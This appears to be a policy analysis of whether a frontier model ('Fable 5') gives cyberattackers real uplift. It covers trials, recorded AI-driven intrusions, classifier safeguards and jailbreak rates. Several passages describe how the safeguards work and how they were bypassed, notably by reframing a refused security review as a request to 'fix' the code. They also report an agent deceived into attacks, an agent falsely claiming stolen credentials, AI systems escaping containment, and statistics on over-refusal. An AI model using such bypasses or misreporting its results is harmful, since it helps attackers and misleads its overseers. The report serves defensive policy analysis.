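Tests of this kind come closest to measuring marginal uplift when they compare a new model with the one before it. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). That is a gain of 23 percentage points for an attacker who leaves all the work to the model and whose best alternative is the older one. The gain could be larger or smaller for the many attackers who would do some of the work themselves.

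### Trials with people

The most careful trial is one that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*) randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three chains of challenges, each representing an attack from start to finish. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

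The researchers could not distinguish most of the gains from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, apparently because AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups.

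A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real gain. The researchers divided 157 people by AI access and again by skill, so each group probably held only a few dozen. A trial of that size can miss a real gain of 18 percentage points, six times the uplift in the example of 5% against 2%. The chatbots of 2025 could therefore still have had a substantial effect on easy tasks, but the trial gives little sign that they could help an unskilled person complete a difficult attack.

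The models in the trial were out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) repeated the challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. An agent can run commands and react to the results, whereas a chatbot only advises the user. Claude Code solved every challenge, taking less than an hour on each and costing less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had to intervene only when a process hung.

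The title's claim about novices is an inference, since the researchers ran the agent themselves. The inference is reasonable for challenges like these, because the prompts required no expertise. It is weaker for a live target whose defenders respond, and Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need active defenders.

The retest is also relevant to the June order, which was still in force when RAND published the results on 25 June. Sonnet and Opus 4.6, which were already on public sale, solved all the challenges. For tasks at that level, attackers already had an alternative to Fable 5 that was almost certain to work, so Fable 5 could add little except speed. Any large gain over the available models had to come from harder tasks, such as the advanced exploit-building that Anthropic claimed Mythos 5 could do.

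Reports on one hacking competition disagree about who benefits most from AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, against 46% of the human-only teams, and the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same event. Digitalisation World's *AI vs. human* helps reconcile the two, reporting that AI could help less experienced teams solve more challenges but that these teams were also 12.5% slower on average. Teams chose whether to enter with an AI agent, so those that did may have been more capable or more motivated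 to begin with.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a EURECOM study of people doing reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, found that novices with AI understood programs about as well as experts did. The tools worked worst for finding vulnerabilities, because false alarms hurt both trust and performance. Models have improved since then, so this problem may have shrunk.

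All of these studies predate the release of Fable 5, and none gave people a Mythos-class model. RAND's control group had no AI, so even that trial measured the uplift from having any model rather than from having a better one. To settle the June dispute, a trial would have to give one group Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards and another group the best older model. It would also have to include skilled attackers, since Lutnick's letter was not about novices.

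### Recorded attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. By its account, the operators used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, including scanning, writing exploits and sorting stolen data. The operators chose the targets, built the system that directed the agents and approved the main steps. They also falsely told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

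The 80 to 90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, not how much it added to the attackers' abilities. A skilled team might have broken into the same organisations by hand with more people or more time. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Outside security researchers doubted how new the campaign was, because it relied largely on ordinary hacking tools. They also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others verify its account.

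By the second half of 2026, the evidence no longer came mainly from the company whose model the attackers had used. In *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the security firm Tenable counted seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026. In one, an attacker Tenable calls JADEPUFFER broke in through an AI workflow platform and went on to database extortion. The count is a rough measure of misuse because it includes incidents in which AI systems escaped containment with no attacker directing them.

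The best-documented cases involve ARTEX, a free tool that a user known as Autumn-27 published in July 2026, supposedly for authorised security testing. It has no model of its own and uses other developers' models to scout targets, exploit flaws and steal data with little human input. The FBI said in a 13 November notice that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August and had sometimes gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

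The attackers varied widely. One Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations and the theft of about 8.2 million records. Most of those attacks used ARTEX. Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for an attack that went through the backup provider ConnectWise to target its customers' systems.

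Some of the largest figures count attempts or possible access rather than successful intrusions. The FBI said that the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer systems, but in iAfrica's account the group only attempted to enter that many, and the security firm Huntress had identified at least 162 as compromised. Reports of the security firm CrowdStrike's findings on the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda also conflict. In one, the group attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days.

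If the lower figures are close to complete, the success rates were about 7% for ConnectWise and under 5% for Vapor Panda. Those rates are $s_1$ in the formula above. Nobody knows $s_0$, the rate the same groups would have achieved with their older methods, so the cases show that AI-assisted attacks work but not how much the AI added. The cases also exclude undetected attacks, which probably include the stealthiest.

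The most useful official judgement came on 30 November from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American government networks. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving tools like ARTEX at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations, though it did not say how many. It said that the tools let attackers work faster and attack more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they target, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Most of the observed effect is therefore on the number of attempts, $N_1$. The FBI's warning that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks is consistent with this, because it means more people can make attempts.

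The cost of an attempt may also be falling towards zero for some attackers. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, and that the attackers then used the stolen keys to run their search for more.

Most of the attackers' ARTEX installations that the FBI examined ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The attackers liked the models' low prices and lack of visible safeguards. The documented attacks are therefore strong evidence that AI helps attackers, but much weaker evidence that attackers need the most advanced American models.

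### Which attackers gain, and where they still get stuck

AISI's tests leave out two difficult parts of a real attack: getting into the network, and then avoiding its defenders or acting faster than they do. Getting in is already becoming easier. ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected entry points such as supplier portals and old services. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while cheap agents can examine everybody, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

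Detection remains a bigger obstacle, since agents generate a lot of activity that defenders can spot. But spotting it helps only if defenders can act in time. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, while deciding to take an important system offline can take an hour. Attackers who want to steal data and leave may not care that they set off an alarm.

Current models probably raise novices' chance of success the most, because it starts close to zero. The RAND studies suggest that an agent can now help them complete attacks on unpatched, undefended systems. But novices are less likely than skilled attackers to notice when a model is wrong or to know what to do when a defender responds. After breaking in, they also may not know how to sell stolen data or collect a ransom without getting caught.

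Established criminal groups already know how to make money from a break-in but lack skilled labour. That makes them the most likely source of a large increase in total harm, even if AI improves each attack only slightly. A South Korean case with seven suspects and more than 90 victims fits that pattern. FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025) reports that Brett Leatherman, an assistant director of the FBI, warned in October 2025, without quantifying the trend, that AI was helping mid-tier criminals come close to the capabilities of states.

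Well-funded state services already have experts and exploits, so a model adds least to their chances against ordinary targets. Vapor Panda's campaign suggests that a model still helps them by letting them attack many organisations at once, although a noisy tool is a drawback for spies who hope to stay hidden for months. Their biggest gain per attack would come against well-protected systems, if a model could find new flaws and combine them into working exploits faster than their own staff. Zero Energy shows that models had begun to do this kind of research by December.

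The public evidence that models add to an attacker's abilities is weakest for foreign military-intelligence users, whom Lutnick's letter named in June. RAND's trial tested novices and moderately skilled people, and the recorded state campaigns mostly show known techniques used on a larger scale. To show that Mythos 5 would have given a foreign military-intelligence service real uplift, officials would need to compare how well the service's experts could attack hardened targets with the model and with their existing tools.

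## Why might safeguards be judged too weak once a model is widely available?

Attackers could get the strongest help from the model behind Fable 5 only by getting past its safeguards. Anthropic said those safeguards were very hard to break, but safeguards that stop almost every attempt will still fail regularly if enough people keep trying. Officials never set out this argument in full, but it is their best reason for treating even a harmless bypass as a warning that the next one could be harmful.

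### What happens to a dangerous request

Anthropic combines several imperfect safeguards so that no single failure is enough to allow misuse, an approach it calls *defence in depth*. If a user asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in a web browser, the first safeguard is the model itself, which Anthropic has trained to decline dangerous requests.

Users can sometimes talk a model out of a refusal, so separate safety classifiers also check the exchange. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes a two-stage check. A probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity content by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A second AI model then examines the exchanges the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether those exchanges are blocked.

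In a July post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
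| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing a known flaw, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The browser exploit is high-risk dual use. Professional testers also write such exploits, but Anthropic said it would block this use until it could better limit access to people it could trust.

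When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Claude's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told about the switch. Developers who build Fable 5 into their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback, according to Anthropic's system card for the June models (2026). Fable 5 therefore performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. An attacker whose request triggers a classifier gets at most the help that a model already on sale would have given.

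The last safeguard is monitoring after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' cloud platforms, and searches it for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. At launch, Anthropic promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Some businesses want no data retained, and in September Anthropic introduced safeguards that it said would give them equivalent protection while still letting it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

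### Missed attacks and blocked work

Anthropic has to choose how suspicious a request must look before a classifier blocks it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless work. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin", a band of requests that it believes are probably harmless but blocks anyway. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that weakens the classifier slightly lets through only requests from this band.

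Attackers are rare among users, which makes it harder to decide how strict a classifier should be. If 100 out of a million requests came from attackers, a classifier that caught 99% of attacks but wrongly flagged 4% of harmless requests would miss one attack and block about 40,000 harmless requests. If Anthropic relaxed it so that it wrongly flagged only 1% but caught 90% of attacks, about 30,000 more harmless requests would go through, and so would nine more attacks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage one attack does.

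Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false-alarm rate. The overall figure also doesn't show that the safeguards affect some fields more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when one independent test counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th. The biology and chemistry classifiers probably caused most of that drop, since Anthropic had set them to divert most requests in those fields.

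The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the cautious setting in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that users were sent back to Opus 4.8 only about 5% of the time, and that the practical alternative was using Opus 4.8 all the time. This is a good argument for most users, but it is less persuasive for security professionals, who lose the stronger model on the work for which they most want it.

Anthropic can also improve the trade-off by making its classifiers more accurate. In August, it rewrote the rules its biology classifier learns from and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). But that took weeks of work after the launch, so a developer that wants to release a model quickly has to start with either a wide margin or a higher risk of missed attacks.

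### How small failure rates add up

A public release gives many people the chance to look for a bypass, and the attackers among them need to succeed only occasionally. Let $n$ be the number of capable attackers, $q$ the chance that any one of them finds a useful bypass on a given day, and $d$ the number of days before Anthropic detects and blocks it. On average, attackers find $nq$ bypasses a day, and the number working at any one time is

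$$n \cdot q \cdot d.$$

With 1,000 attackers, a daily chance of 0.1% and a delay of three days, attackers find one bypass a day and three are active at once. A single attacker would wait nearly three years for a success on average, so the safeguards could seem almost unbreakable to each person testing them and still fail every day. Other numbers give very different results:

| Capable attackers | Daily chance for each | Days to detection | New bypasses | Average number active |
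|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 1 a day | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 a day | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 1 a day | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 10 a day | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 3 | 1 every 100 days | 0.03 |

All these numbers are invented, and the true values are unknown. Fable 5 reached hundreds of millions of people, but nobody knows how many of them had both the skill and the wish to break its safeguards. The daily chance changes whenever Anthropic updates a classifier or attackers get better tools. Anthropic can measure the delay only for bypasses it catches, so its average would leave out the longest-lasting ones.

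The calculation also assumes that attackers work independently. But many of them try the same known techniques, so one weakness might let in dozens of people in a day, and then nobody might succeed for months. The average number of successes could be the same, but the bad days would be much worse.

Sharing bypasses has a similar effect. If each of the three active bypasses reached 20 people, 60 could use the model's blocked abilities at once. But Anthropic can easily find a technique posted on a public forum, so sharing should also shorten the delay. Bypasses that a criminal group or intelligence service keeps to itself are the most likely to last.

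Even quick detection can come too late. Some attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours, so finding a bypass after a day would not stop an attack that fast. Closing an account may not stop the attacker either, because they can open another under a false name. If Anthropic cannot reliably check users' nationality, it will also struggle to tell whether a banned user has returned.

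### What a later fix cannot recover

When Anthropic closes a bypass, attackers keep whatever they already obtained through it. A working exploit remains useful until the software's maker issues a patch and users install it. Anthropic may be able to use the 30-day record to identify which flaw the attacker learned about and warn the maker.

Copying Fable 5's abilities through distillation could have a longer-lasting effect. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude into competing models in authoritarian countries. The owner of such a copy can run it without Anthropic's classifiers or release it publicly.

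Skill at cyberattacks can come from general coding ability, so a rival might be able to distill some of that skill from Fable 5 without a cybersecurity jailbreak, by training a model on its answers to ordinary programming questions. The cybersecurity classifiers aren't meant to block those questions, so Anthropic has a separate classifier that checks for signs of distillation and sends suspicious requests to Opus 4.8.

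This kind of leakage is slower and more visible than the theft of one exploit because a rival normally needs many answers. The copy is also likely to be weaker than the original. But this leakage fits the concern about foreign military intelligence better than a criminal's one-off bypass does, since a state can afford thousands of accounts and has a lasting use for the copy.

A state might also avoid the safeguards altogether. Anthropic wrote in its June system card that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the model's parameters. Such a theft would presumably expose its hacking abilities too. Taking Fable 5 off sale would not reduce this risk, so the risk cannot support an argument based on wide availability.

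### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic accepts that people will find bypasses but argues that most of them don't matter. It distinguishes harmful jailbreaks, which may be narrow or universal, from minor ones, which release only probably harmless material within the safety margin. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had discovered a universal one. If so, the relevant daily chance is that of finding a serious bypass, which could be thousands of times smaller than the chance of finding any bypass.

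This reply is stronger for long attacks. An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, takes 32 steps. If a jailbreak worked on 90% of requests and each step took one request, an attacker would complete all 32 without a block only about 3% of the time. Each block slows the attacker and leaves a record that Anthropic can find. The stated aim is to make serious jailbreaks so slow and expensive that the company can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

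But an attacker can get around part of this by using Fable 5 only for the steps other models cannot do. Someone who needs one difficult exploit can use older tools to scout the target and steal the data. A narrow jailbreak that unlocked exploit-building would then be enough, even if Fable 5 refused everything else.

Perfect resistance to jailbreaks was never a realistic condition for bringing the model back. In June the programmer Simon Willison read in Axios that one way out of the dispute was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, and he took this as a sign that Fable 5 might be gone for some time. Officials lifted the order while Anthropic was still saying that probably no developer could achieve perfect resistance, so they must have accepted some rate of failure, though they have not said what rate.

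### What testers found

Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and reported no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. An external partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques. However, the UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in what Anthropic called a brief initial testing window.

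A thousand hours of bounty testing is a lot for one company, but 1,000 attackers each spending an hour a day would match it every day. By a standard statistical rule, finding nothing in 1,000 hours is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three successes per 1,000 hours. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic put the total across all testers at thousands of hours. That lowers the limit, but probably not enough to rule out a success every few days among those 1,000 attackers. Most attackers are surely less productive than paid experts, so the real rate is likely to be lower, but the tests cannot show that it is low enough.

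Outside tests found more weaknesses, although their seriousness is unclear. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the AI security group 0DIN found 11 previously known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN has an interest in showing that jailbreaks are common, but its count also supports Anthropic's claim to have made Fable 5 much harder to break. These jailbreaks are consistent with the external partner's result if they concerned other subjects or took more than one message.

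*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests of ten kinds and found that both models resisted most automated attacks. Most of the successful attacks adapted after each failure, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. This gives some support to the scale argument, because attacks succeeded mainly through persistence.

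A well-known jailbreaker also claimed publicly in June to have obtained useful information from Fable 5 on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this did not amount to a jailbreak of its safety systems, that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. SecurityWeek also reports that Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content. That is reassuring about the kinds of misuse Anthropic knows how to recognise, but a usage review is less likely to reveal a new technique that makes harmful work look harmless.

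The record of earlier safeguards gives officials reason to doubt that "no universal jailbreak" would stay true for long. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that led the company to redesign Claude's classifiers. In February 2026, four months before Fable 5 came out, the UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against what it called "the best defended systems". It had also found some bypass in every system it tested, although safeguards were improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Anthropic wrote in June that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

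### The repair and what followed

Anthropic claims to block the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but a persistent attacker might still get through. If a technique worked 1% of the time and each try were independent, an attacker who tried it 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. However, Anthropic says that the answers that get through may lack enough detail to help an attacker, and 99 blocked attempts ought to attract attention. The figure is therefore good evidence that Anthropic fixed this particular weakness, but it is almost no evidence of how well the safeguards would block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

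In a footnote to its June post, Anthropic conceded that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch than software flaws. A programmer can add the missing check to the billing website and know that the flaw is fixed, but a classifier has to recognise every way of phrasing a dangerous request. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags.

Anthropic says CAISI praised the safeguards, but an unnamed official claims that CAISI and the NSA found the first changes inadequate. Both could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but too weak against Amazon's technique. CAISI's test results would settle the question, but the public has only these two accounts of them.

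By September Anthropic was making a slightly narrower claim. Its system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, since one could in principle receive a lower rating. Anthropic also had less outside scrutiny to cite. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AISI did not get to test the model before its release, though neither side said that their cooperation had ended.

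Fable 5.1 also lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, but it still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code the user may not have. Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers. Within three months, then, Anthropic had decided to allow much of the behaviour that had alarmed officials in June. This is consistent with its claim that the behaviour was mainly defensive, and suggests that the June fix did more to end the dispute than to reduce the danger.

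### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious Amazon's finding was. Security researchers already rate ordinary software flaws on a common scale, and in July Anthropic proposed one for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four criteria determine the rating:

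- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. This is marginal uplift under another name.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

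The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, and may raise it but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the rating is CJS-0. At the other extreme, a public prompt that switched off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would rate CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026).

Suppose someone posts a technique that gets Fable 5 to find missing checks like the one on the billing website. It works on the first try and on many different sites, and anyone can copy it, so it rates highly on the last three criteria. But older models can find the same missing checks, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however many people use it. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would also be rated CJS-0.

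Suppose a foreign intelligence service spends months developing a private technique to make Fable 5 build an exploit for one unknown browser flaw that only a leading expert could have found. This jailbreak would score four, the maximum, for capability gain, but zero for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability, and zero for discoverability because it took months of specialist work. Adding the scores would therefore greatly understate how serious it is. Anthropic would let the assessor raise the level for an unusually dangerous result, but the rating would then depend on the assessor's judgement.

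The CJS scale also rates one jailbreak at a time, while the argument about wide availability concerns how often new ones appear. Ten CJS-0 findings in a week would not show whether a CJS-4 was close. To estimate that risk, officials would need to know how much effort testers had spent, how close they had come to a CJS-4 and how long Anthropic took to notice them.

Capability gain can decide the result alone, so it matters who measures it. Anthropic can do it fastest because it has the model, the logs and the staff, but it also has an interest in a low rating, which protects its product. The measurer also chooses which rival models to compare with and how hard to try to get the same result from them. Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* presents the proposal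 as a bid to set rules for the whole industry. Those partners have conflicts of interest too. Amazon, for example, is a large investor in Anthropic and also reported the June bypass.

CAISI has the access and expertise to check a rating, but it belongs to the department that issued the order, so a high rating from it could look like a justification after the fact. The UK AISI is further from that dispute but depends on developers for early access. In the most credible arrangement, the developer would give a quick first rating so it could start on a repair, and an outside body would then repeat the capability test. That body would need to name the models it compared and publish the results, but not the technique. In June, such a test would have let outsiders check whether Amazon's finding gave attackers anything new.

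## Does a restriction help if other models can do the same?

Restricting a model prevents harm only if the attacker's next-best tool is worse. Older and cheaper models seem to have been good enough to find the kind of flaws described in Amazon's report, so taking Fable 5 off sale probably protected nobody from that. The models anyone could download in the summer of 2026 were clearly worse at building the hardest exploits, so a restriction could have mattered there for some months.

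### The substitution objection

Suppose ten thieves each attack a different billing website, and Fable 5 would help nine of them succeed. If GPT-5.5 would also help nine, taking Fable 5 away saves no websites, because the thieves would switch to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 would help only three, taking Fable 5 away saves six.

flyingpenguin's blog post *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* objects that the same bypass works on GPT-5.5, which had no controls, and argues that a coherent rule would cover a capability rather than a company. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help finding and patching flaws.

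The reasoning comes from an earlier debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed judging such models by their *marginal risk*, the risk they add beyond that from closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines. An analyst using its six-step framework names the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of the risk open models add, assesses how easily defenders could cope with that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The paper found that much of the research on misuse had skipped some of these steps, so it could not show how much risk open models added.

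In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, weighed the marginal risks of open-weight models and recommended monitoring them for the time being instead of restricting them. Two years later the department issued the order against Fable 5 without publishing any assessment of the model's marginal risk.

### What Amazon's researchers asked for

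Katie Moussouris has given the most detailed outside account of Amazon's work. According to her company, Luta Security, the researchers took open-source code with publicly recorded flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked it to fix the same code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches. Kahn points out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026) that an attacker could use the same request to locate a flaw.

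In Anthropic's comparison, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 matched both Fable 5's flaw-finding and its one exploit demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it did not say how many attempts each model needed. A model that succeeded once in 20 tries and one that succeeded every time would both count as able to do the task.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. In June, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. If she was right, few people could have repeated the work. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which would have given both a chance to dispute its results.

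Moussouris wrote her review at Anthropic's request, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that label does not address any of her technical claims.

Her review is good evidence of what the researchers asked for and what they got. It is weaker evidence about other models, because she does not report running the prompts on them herself. In July she predicted, as an expert, that other frontier models would find the same bugs (Luta Security, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*).

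Amazon's choice of code also limits what we can conclude from the comparison. Known and planted flaws are useful for testing safeguards because the tester already knows the answer. But the published flaws may have been described in other models' training data, and planted ones may be easier to find than flaws that have survived years of expert review. Weaker models would therefore probably have found these flaws even if the same request could have led Fable 5 to much harder ones.

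### The open letter

On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. SC Media gives the letter's title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Just over 40 people had signed it by that evening and about 100 by the next day, including security specialists at Nvidia, Adobe, Google and Sophos.

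The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do what Amazon had described. According to Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they also warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

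Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed the letter had not yet read Amazon's paper, so the letter is not a replication either. Because the signers use these models for security work every day, their testimony is fairly persuasive about routine flaw-finding, where it matches Anthropic's test results.

The claim "not uniquely good" is much harder to defend for Mythos 5. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model. Stamos himself told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack chain (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

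The signatories also complained that the order took the best models away from defenders. But if rival models were just as good, defenders could switch to them as easily as attackers could, and neither group would lose much. The two complaints are consistent only if defenders and attackers lost different things. Vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 with its full abilities, while attackers lost Fable 5, which would give them those abilities only if its safeguards failed.

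### What the same request might have unlocked

According to CyberScoop, officials concluded that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. The inference is reasonable, but it does not address whether other models can do the same things. If they can, adversaries may gain nothing by getting past the safeguards.

A better reply is that a few easy outputs do not show how much a bypass can release. Zvi Mowshowitz describes this reply, before rejecting it, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. If a bear escapes from its cage and eats two flowers, the keeper worries about the escape, even if eating the flowers did no harm. No official has publicly set out the argument this fully.

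The strength of this argument depends on how the bypass worked. If it had switched off the classifiers, a user could have asked for a complete attack, even though Amazon's examples were harmless. But the accounts suggest that it only got Fable 5 to do one kind of task, repairing code. Stamos pointed out that Amazon did not claim anyone could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug.

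Even a bypass limited to repairs could be dangerous. An attacker might ask Fable 5 to fix a program containing a flaw that no other model can find, then compare the repaired code with the original to locate the flaw before the program's maker does. Anthropic classes finding such flaws as a high-risk use that Fable 5 should block. Its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it cannot show whether the request would have worked on harder ones.

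Mowshowitz replies that an attacker who has to work out the flaw from the repair and then build the exploit gets no meaningful help beyond what Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would give. He is probably right about novices. But a military-intelligence service employs people to build exploits, and a supply of unknown flaws could save them a lot of work.

Officials could also argue that "other models can do it" hides large differences in reliability. The best evidence for this came a month after the order, when the British and American testing bodies jointly examined Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the most capable American models on two tests:

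| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: full completions in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench: browser flaws turned into full control of the program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

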